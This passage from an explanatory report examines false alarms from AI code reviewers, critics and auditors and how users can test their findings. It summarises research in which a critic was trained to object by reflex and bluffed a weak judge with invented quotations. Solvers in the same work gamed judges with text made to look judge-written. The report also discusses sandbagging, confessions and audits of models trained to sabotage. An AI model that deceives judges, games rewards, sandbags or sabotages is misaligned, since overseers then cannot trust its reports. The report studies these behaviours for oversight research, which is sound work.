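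Instructions alone could make the reviewer report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many findings as possible. Changing them mostly reduces either missed problems or false alarms while increasing the other. But better tools reduced both. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

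Another risk is that when a reviewer rarely comments, teams may treat its silence as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn against this, and the warning matters more when developers have chosen to let the reviewer miss some bugs.

### A critic rewarded for objecting

If a critic misleads the judge scoring an answer, a sound answer can get a low score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a critic alongside a judge at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Training against a fixed judge usually leads to reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and gets higher scores for worse answers.

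Each round of the debate had four steps:

1. The solver wrote a solution.
2. The critic read it and wrote a short comment for the judge.
3. The judge voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

One model played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The critic's usual instructions were to point out the decisive error in a wrong answer and to confirm a right one.

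The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell when it trained without a critic, but peaked at 74.7% and mostly stayed there when it trained with one. A solver trained on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on votes and training on correct answers. Some of the stability may have come from slower training, because the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

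By the end of training, the critic nevertheless rarely agreed that an answer was right, although roughly three quarters of the answers were. It had agreed often early in training, but the reward favored objecting. If the critic confirmed a right answer and all eight votes went to the solver, the critic got nothing. An objection that won even one vote earned 0.125, and false objections were not penalized. Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct, and it ended up behaving the same way.

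Some of the late objections were fair, since a solution can skip steps and still reach the right answer. Others were nitpicks, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of votes. A critic that over-reports can evidently still improve training if the judge checks its objections.

The results were worse when the judge couldn't check the critic's claims. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

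In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, so right answers must often have scored badly. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### How much harm did the wrong scores do?

One experiment with the weakened judge provides indirect evidence about the effect of invented problems. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false. The solver soon learned to ignore its instruction and solve the problems properly, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge believed many of them, and its verdicts became less accurate. Still, the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in a debate without these instructions.

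Wrong scores may do little harm if right answers still score higher on average. Suppose a critic leads people to reject 90% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Right answers then pass 70% of the time and wrong ones 10%, so training still favours right answers, although the signal is noisier.

The harm could be greater if the false alarms follow a pattern. If the critic mostly objects to correct solutions that use an unfamiliar method, the solver can raise its score by avoiding that method, without making its answers more correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a coding model trained to please its reviewer might similarly produce "overly cautious or stylised outputs", though they argue this and don't present it as a measured result.

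The debates provide some evidence that a model can learn to deflect complaints. When the solver could reply to the critic in front of the weakened judge, it began to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. But the solver that faced no critic learned worse tricks, such as inserting text made to look as if the judge had written it, so the critic seems to have reduced gaming overall in this study.

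### Teaching the critic with correct labels

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers and kept the solver fixed. When they rewarded the critic for judging the solution correctly, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well, even on new problems. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge tended not to change its verdict.

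Inability therefore doesn't fully explain why the critic constantly objected in the debates. The model could learn to recognise a right answer, but the debate reward gave it no incentive to say so. The slow progress under the other reward shows that even a critic that correctly finds nothing wrong may struggle to convince a weak judge, in which case it gets no credit for its report.

### Confessions

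A model can also report problems in its own work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate "confession" after its answer when asked. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

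Because of this separation, a false confession can't lower a sound answer's score in training, and the model isn't rewarded for making its answers harder to criticize. But people who read the confessions can still waste time on false ones.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of runs. This is a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher.

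There is a breakdown for five tests of hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. Three of the figures below come from *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news summary of the research, and the 7.6% comes from Analytics Vidhya's *How Confessions Can Keep Language Models Honest?* (2025).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% of runs | 7.6% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

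By these figures, the model failed to confess about 16% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about 21% of the runs without a hallucination. About 78% of its confessions were true. Hallucinations would probably be less common in everyday use than in tests designed to provoke them. If they occurred in 5% of answers and the error rates stayed the same, only about 18% of confessions would be true.

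These tests may not be typical of OpenAI's 12 evaluations. In 11 of them, the model confessed to at least half of its violations. OpenAI attributes most errors in the confessions to honest confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to deceive the reward model that scored its confessions. It used the same weak model to score both answers and confessions. The answers got better at fooling the weak model, but the confessions became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every violation. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happened because an admission is easy to verify, since the model can point to what it did wrong. That explanation doesn't cover false confessions, which have no real violation to point to. But confessions in that experiment were also highly accurate when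 the answer had followed the instructions.

Barak and colleagues then compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to admit misbehavior that had occurred and to count it as a failure to follow instructions. It changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, because even before training the model usually denied misbehaving or didn't mention it. More true confessions without many more false ones would suggest that the model had become better at telling whether it had misbehaved, not just more ready to confess.

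Results seemed to get worse on one test, which checked for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) when a high score would stop the model's release. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid the high score.

### Audits of models with no planted fault

In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for hidden goals or harmful behaviour in a model. Researchers often test auditing methods on models with a planted fault. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that false alarms matter more when the investigator doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

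Egler and colleagues had an AI agent audit eight models fine-tuned for harmful purposes and five fine-tuned for harmless ones. With its full set of tools, the agent detected 6.2% of the harmful cases at a threshold that produced no false alarms, 56.2% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 60.1% at a rate of 5%. The harmless models received only 100 audits, so the difference between the first two thresholds was a single false alarm. Measuring such low rates reliably would require many more harmless controls.

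In another test, the AI auditor usually reported a fault that wasn't there. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 samples of 50 answers from a model and asked it to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. One of the models was an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted quirk. The auditor's verdict depended on the instructions that Llama had received:

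| Instructions to Llama | Auditor concluded "no hidden quirk" |
|---|---|
| Forbidden to deny having goals | 8% of trials |
| Two milder versions | 49% and 53% |

Under the strict instructions, the auditor correctly reported finding nothing in 18% of trials on a second clean control, which had been trained further on the answers of another model without a planted quirk. When pressed to name a goal, the models tended to make one up, typically maximising user engagement, and the auditor repeated it. Because the invention began with the model under audit, asking the auditor to be more careful might not have helped unless the auditor also discounted answers given under pressure.

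Models vary widely in how readily they make such false confessions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked three models about four traits that none of them had been trained to have, such as making up citations. Llama 3.3 70B confessed to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Llama's answers also depended on wording, as it said yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked whether it had a "secret objective".

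Self-reports can also err by reporting too few problems. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models asked to predict their own behaviour tend to understate how often they act harmfully.

A more realistic audit had better results, but a human researcher reviewed the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two versions without this training. An AI agent tested all five, and a researcher who didn't know which were which read its reports and some of the conversations. The researcher identified all five correctly. For each version without the sabotage training, the researcher put the chance of sabotage below 50% but noted some red flags that a real audit would have followed up.

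The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models, even though it had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual conversations. The serious findings got lost when the agent summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser signs of bad behaviour. The clean models showed plenty of lesser signs too. These weren't necessarily invented, but they hid the findings that mattered, as people fear false alarms will.

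Here too, the results depended on what the model was asked to find. When Treutlein and colleagues asked a grading model to look for any flaws, even subtle ones, that could indicate sabotage, it found some in the clean models. When they asked only for clear signs of sabotage, it found none in them.

### When does a missed danger justify more false alarms?

A good argument for tolerating false alarms is that someone can dismiss one in a few minutes, while a missed security hole or act of sabotage could do enormous harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then under the threshold rule given earlier, the critic should report any problem with more than a 1% chance of being real.

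That rule assumes that someone checks every report. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 code changes are dangerous and the critic discriminates as well as the weaker model in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1.8. The last column shows what happens if people have time to check only 50 reports, chosen at random.

| Threshold | Reports | Dangers among them | Dangers found in 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 534 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
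| Middle | 306 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| High | 34 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

If people can check every report, they find about twice as many dangers with the low threshold as with the high one. But if they can check only 50, they find about a fifth as many with the low threshold as with the high one, however harmful a miss may be. Good ranking would remove this disadvantage, because people could start with the reports most likely to be real.

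Even when people have enough time to check the extra reports, doing so takes a lot of work. Lowering the threshold from high to low adds 500 reports and finds five more dangers, or 100 extra reports for each additional danger. At ten minutes a report, that is about 17 hours of work per danger.

The checks on reported problems also have to be accurate. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), lowering the threshold for flagging sabotage raised the share that AI-assisted human auditors caught from 51% to 82%, but it also raised their false-alarm rate from 31% to 73%. If a second check is no better at telling sabotage from sound work, it won't reliably remove the false alarms.

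A low threshold for reporting problems is therefore justified when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, people or tests can check the reports reliably, and there is either enough capacity to check them all or a good way to rank them. A reported crash that an automatic test can confirm in seconds meets these conditions much more easily than an auditor's suspicion about a model's goals.

When a critic's reports serve only to train another model, nobody has to read them, so false alarms don't use up anyone's attention. This helps to justify the over-sensitive training checks mentioned earlier. The remaining danger is that the model being trained learns from the pattern of false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues therefore train the reviewer that developers use as a separate task, and they monitor how well it works when it grades the coding model's output.

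## How can a user tell real findings from invented ones?

A user with a list of possible problems can reword the request or check each problem. Rewording the request mostly moves the reporting threshold, so some real findings disappear along with the invented ones. Checking a finding against something outside the model, such as a test, adds evidence the model didn't have, which can remove invented problems while keeping most of the real ones.

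### What can better wording do?

The simplest change is to ask whether there is a problem instead of asking the model to find one. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compares five requests about the same texts. One asks "Does this text have errors?" and another says the text has errors and tells the model to find them. The other three give an exact number of errors that is correct, two too high or about two too low. The paper concludes that framing distorts error counts, which is a good reason not to name a number. Even the neutral question came with instructions to number the errors and give a total, so it may still have encouraged the model to find some.

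A user can also tell the model that "nothing found" is an acceptable answer. No published experiment seems to have compared the same review request with and without this statement. The clinical audit showed that the statement is not enough on its own. In the *best practices* for its coding agent, Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound". It recommends limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, because acting on every finding leads to needless code.

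Severity limits are common in commercial tools. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex flags only issues in the two most urgent classes on GitHub. But such limits can hide real bugs. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that a model told to "be conservative" may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers too minor. The user has then created an elicitation gap. Precision usually rises but the hit rate can fall, so a team that has just switched to a better model may think it is worse at finding bugs.

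The guide suggests asking for every finding, with a confidence level and a severity, and filtering the list in a later step. If the list won't be filtered, it suggests setting a concrete limit, such as leaving out only style or naming issues. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* repeats the warning for a newer model. Neither guide gives figures, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri got many empty lists after telling agents to avoid noise, which fits the advice.

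Anthropic's advice to report everything seems to conflict with its advice to report only what affects correctness, and which to follow depends on how the findings will be used. A limit makes sense if a coding agent will act on every finding, because each false one may damage correct code. The list can be longer if a person or a test will check the findings first.

Asking a model for confidence levels helps only if the findings with higher levels are real more often. No controlled test seems to show that asking for them reduces invented problems, but a user can count how many findings at each level turn out to be real. If 11 of 20 findings labelled "90% sure" are real, that label is right about 55% of the time. If findings labelled "50% sure" are real just as often, sorting by confidence won't help separate real findings from invented ones.

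### Running the proposed fix

A model that reports a bug can usually write a fix, and the user can run it. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The results decide the final verdict:

| Original program | Proposed fix | Final verdict |
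|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original, because the fix would break it |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests alone and ask the model again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests. If that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

The next table shows HumanEval results for the request that asks for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Each cell gives the share of correct programs rejected, then the share of buggy programs accepted. The rates without the filter come from new runs, so they differ somewhat from those given earlier.

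| Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% / 0% | 23% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% / 2% | 9% / 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% / 5% | 27% / 6% |
| Mistral Small | 50% / 4% | 16% / 5% |

The filter raises Claude's d′, a measure of how well it tells buggy programs from correct ones, from about 2.2 to 3.2. If Claude had reached 9% false alarms only by becoming more cautious, it would have accepted about 21% of the buggy programs instead of 3%.

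But the filter had the benchmark's tests, which were good enough to tell most correct programs from buggy ones. Users seldom have tests that good, and those who do could run them without asking a model anything. The remaining false alarms probably come mostly from GPT-4o's extra tests, some of which may require things that the description doesn't. On QuixBugs, a set of 40 programs whose tests are often shallow, the filter made four of the five models each accept one more buggy program.

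*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) covers a more realistic case, in which no test exists and a model has to write one for each warning. The warnings included 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. Tests written with GPT-5.5 removed 102 of the false alarms and none of the bugs. Two other systems, which let a model make the final decision, removed 22 to 25 more false alarms but dismissed 14 and 18 of the 40 real bugs. The comparison is a little unfair to one of these systems, BugLens, because BugLens also considered security impact, which the answer key did not account for.

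Some commercial AI reviewers now include a step that checks their findings. Anthropic describes a code review service in which several agents look for different types of issue, and a further step checks each possible issue against how the code behaves.

### Turning a criticism into a significance test

Statistical models allow a similar check. In Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo) writes each criticism as a short program that computes one number from a dataset. If the criticism is that a model of radon levels in houses ignores the difference between basements and first floors, the number could be the difference between the two averages. The system then takes four steps:

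1. It uses the statistical model to simulate many datasets.
2. It computes the number for the real data and for every simulated dataset.
3. It finds the share of simulated datasets whose number is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
4. It multiplies the p-value by the number of criticisms and discards the criticism unless the result is below a limit such as 0.01.

The multiplication matters because a critic that makes many attempts will sometimes appear to find a fault by chance. If it makes 24 independent criticisms, and a sound model has a 1% chance of failing the test for each, the model will fail at least one test about 21% of the time.

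In one trial, the researchers created artificial radon data that depended on the floor and on uranium levels, and added two irrelevant columns as decoys. The model under review left out the floor. Of 20 criticisms, five passed the test. Four correctly pointed to the floor, and the fifth correctly noted that the model got the range of radon values wrong, but not why. An ordinary critic without the test prompted revisions that often added every available column. On datasets with nothing to find, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the limit the researchers had set, so a user can choose the rate in advance, which isn't possible by rewording a request.

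The method works only for models that can simulate data, and it tests the number but not the written explanation with it. With enough data, even a trivial difference will pass the test, so a statistically significant criticism may still be as unimportant as many of the small steps in the clinical audit.

### Why does agreement between models prove so little?

Another common check is to ask more models. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a month of searching for flaws in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard with teams of AI agents whose job was to knock down each other's findings. In its final form, the process had four stages:

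- **Stage A.** One agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't. The opponents see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't sway them.
- **Stage B.** Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it, with different amounts of background information.
- **Stage C.** An agent tests the flaw by running code. Other agents reassess its severity, which they lowered in eight of nine measured cases.
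- **Stage D.** A model from a different developer reviews what is left.

Of about 171 candidates, about 36 (21%) survived. Stage A removed about 63% of the candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest, leaving few for the later stages to remove. Agarwal estimated these figures afterwards because the process changed during the month. Four of the surviving findings received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Agarwal did not test what each stage contributed or how many real flaws the process discarded.

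The testing stage exists because agents had wrongly reported a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching how the software responds. Ten agents reviewed the finding, and all of them confirmed it. (Agarwal sometimes writes that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but that is the number in the whole campaign.) Then a new agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing. All the reviewers had assumed that valid padding means the software has recovered the real key, which isn't true of the altered copies.

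A simple calculation shows why so many endorsements were such weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of real flaws and 30% of invented ones. One endorsement then triples the odds that a flaw is real, and ten independent endorsements multiply them by about 59,000. But suppose one invented flaw in ten rests on a mistake that every copy of the model makes. All the reviewers will endorse those flaws, so unanimous agreement can multiply the odds by at most ten, however many reviewers there are. If 5% of candidates are real, a unanimously endorsed one is at most about 34% likely to be real.

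Unanimous rejection can be wrong for the same reason. The agents all dismissed an overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file. An agent with a different task later triggered it with 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw became one of the four catalogued vulnerabilities.

A model from another developer gives a better second opinion than another copy of the same model because it is less likely to share a mistake, but its opinion doesn't replace a test. In one campaign, OpenAI's Codex found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that Claude agents had approved.

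### When a tool misleads the reviewer

Users can also give a model the output of an analysis tool, but the tool may be wrong. As described earlier, Liu and Gao found that false assurances that a check exists misled models more than false alarms that one is missing. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the model checks the code. One DeepSeek model disputed the note it was given in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of those to false assurances. When asked in a separate request to check each note against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

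With separate checking, however, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. The true warnings said only that a function lacked some guarantee, which isn't necessarily a bug. Still, a user who asks a model to recheck a list of findings should expect to lose some real ones.

Liu and Gao also tested whether better instructions would help. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised the detection of vulnerable functions from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose that wording. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. They got better results by checking the notes in a separate request and then showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. This raised detection from 54% to 66% on new functions, although a second model gained only 6 points, which could also be chance.

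Users should be most careful with reassuring claims. A user should check a claim like "the scanner confirmed this input is safe" before giving it to a reviewer, or leave it out.

### From a claim to a test

Suppose a model makes the false claim from the start of this report, that the loop in `count_negatives` runs past the end of the list and will crash, and that the limit should be `len(numbers) - 1`. A user can check this claim in five steps.

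1. **Turn the report into a prediction.** Ask for a specific input, the result that the description requires and the result that the reviewer expects. For the list [3, −1], the description requires 1 and the report predicts a crash. Jin and Chen recommend asking for a counterexample and the exact requirement that the code breaks, though they haven't tested this.
2. **Check what the report takes for granted.** Make sure that the line it criticises exists and that the documentation doesn't already describe the behaviour.
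3. **Run the original program on that input.**
4. **Run the proposed fix on the same input.**
5. **Put the alleged bug into the program on purpose and run it again.** If the test still passes, it can't detect the bug and its earlier result means nothing.

| Loop limit | Result for [3, −1] |
|---|---|
| `len(numbers)`, the original | 1, which is correct |
| `len(numbers) - 1`, the proposed fix | 0, because it skips the last number |
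| `len(numbers) + 1`, the alleged bug | Crash |

The original works, the fix breaks it, and the test catches the bug when it is really there. The report is invented.

When a bug is real, the original code fails the test and the fixed version passes. If the function used `<= 0`, a report that it counts zeros would predict 2 for the list [0, −1], where the description requires 1. The original would return 2 and the fixed version 1. Checking that the fix removes the failure is important because a test can also raise a false alarm. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a leak in an encryption library, but it had detected a value that the test itself had computed.

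If a model runs the tests, the user should ask to see the commands and their output, not just a claim that the bug is confirmed. Failing to reproduce a bug doesn't always refute it. One run without a crash is enough to refute a claim that the function crashes on every list. But a bug that depends on rare timing or an unusual file, like the one in lcms2, may take many attempts to reproduce, and is best labeled "unconfirmed" until then.

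### What if there is nothing to run?

An essay or a policy has no tests, but a user can still ask for the equivalent of a failing input. For a policy, that is a case where the rules give the wrong result. Suppose a model says that two clauses of a travel policy contradict each other on refunds. The user can imagine an employee who paid with a personal card and cancelled three days ahead, and apply each clause to that case. The contradiction is real if one clause grants the refund and the other refuses it, but not if one of them covers only company cards. For an argument in an essay, the equivalent is a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. A factual objection needs a source that the user can open.

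A user could also check a finding about a text by comparing independent readings of it. In Agarwal's work on the C++ standard, agents sent 587 small programs to several compilers, looked for disagreements about what the standard allows, and then checked the wording to see which compiler was right. Two people could likewise apply the same policy clause to the same case separately. If they reach different results, the clause is probably unclear.

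A user can also look for an explanation outside the passage, since the author may already have admitted the limitation elsewhere. In the C++ work, several agents confirmed a "defect" that was a deliberate decision, recorded only in a proposal's change history. Asking the author might have settled the question quickly.

Some complaints, such as that an essay is too cautious, are matters of judgement that no concrete example can settle. The user can still rewrite the passage to remove the alleged fault and submit it in a new session. If the model makes the same complaint again, the complaint probably has little to do with the passage. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works, but it takes only one more request.
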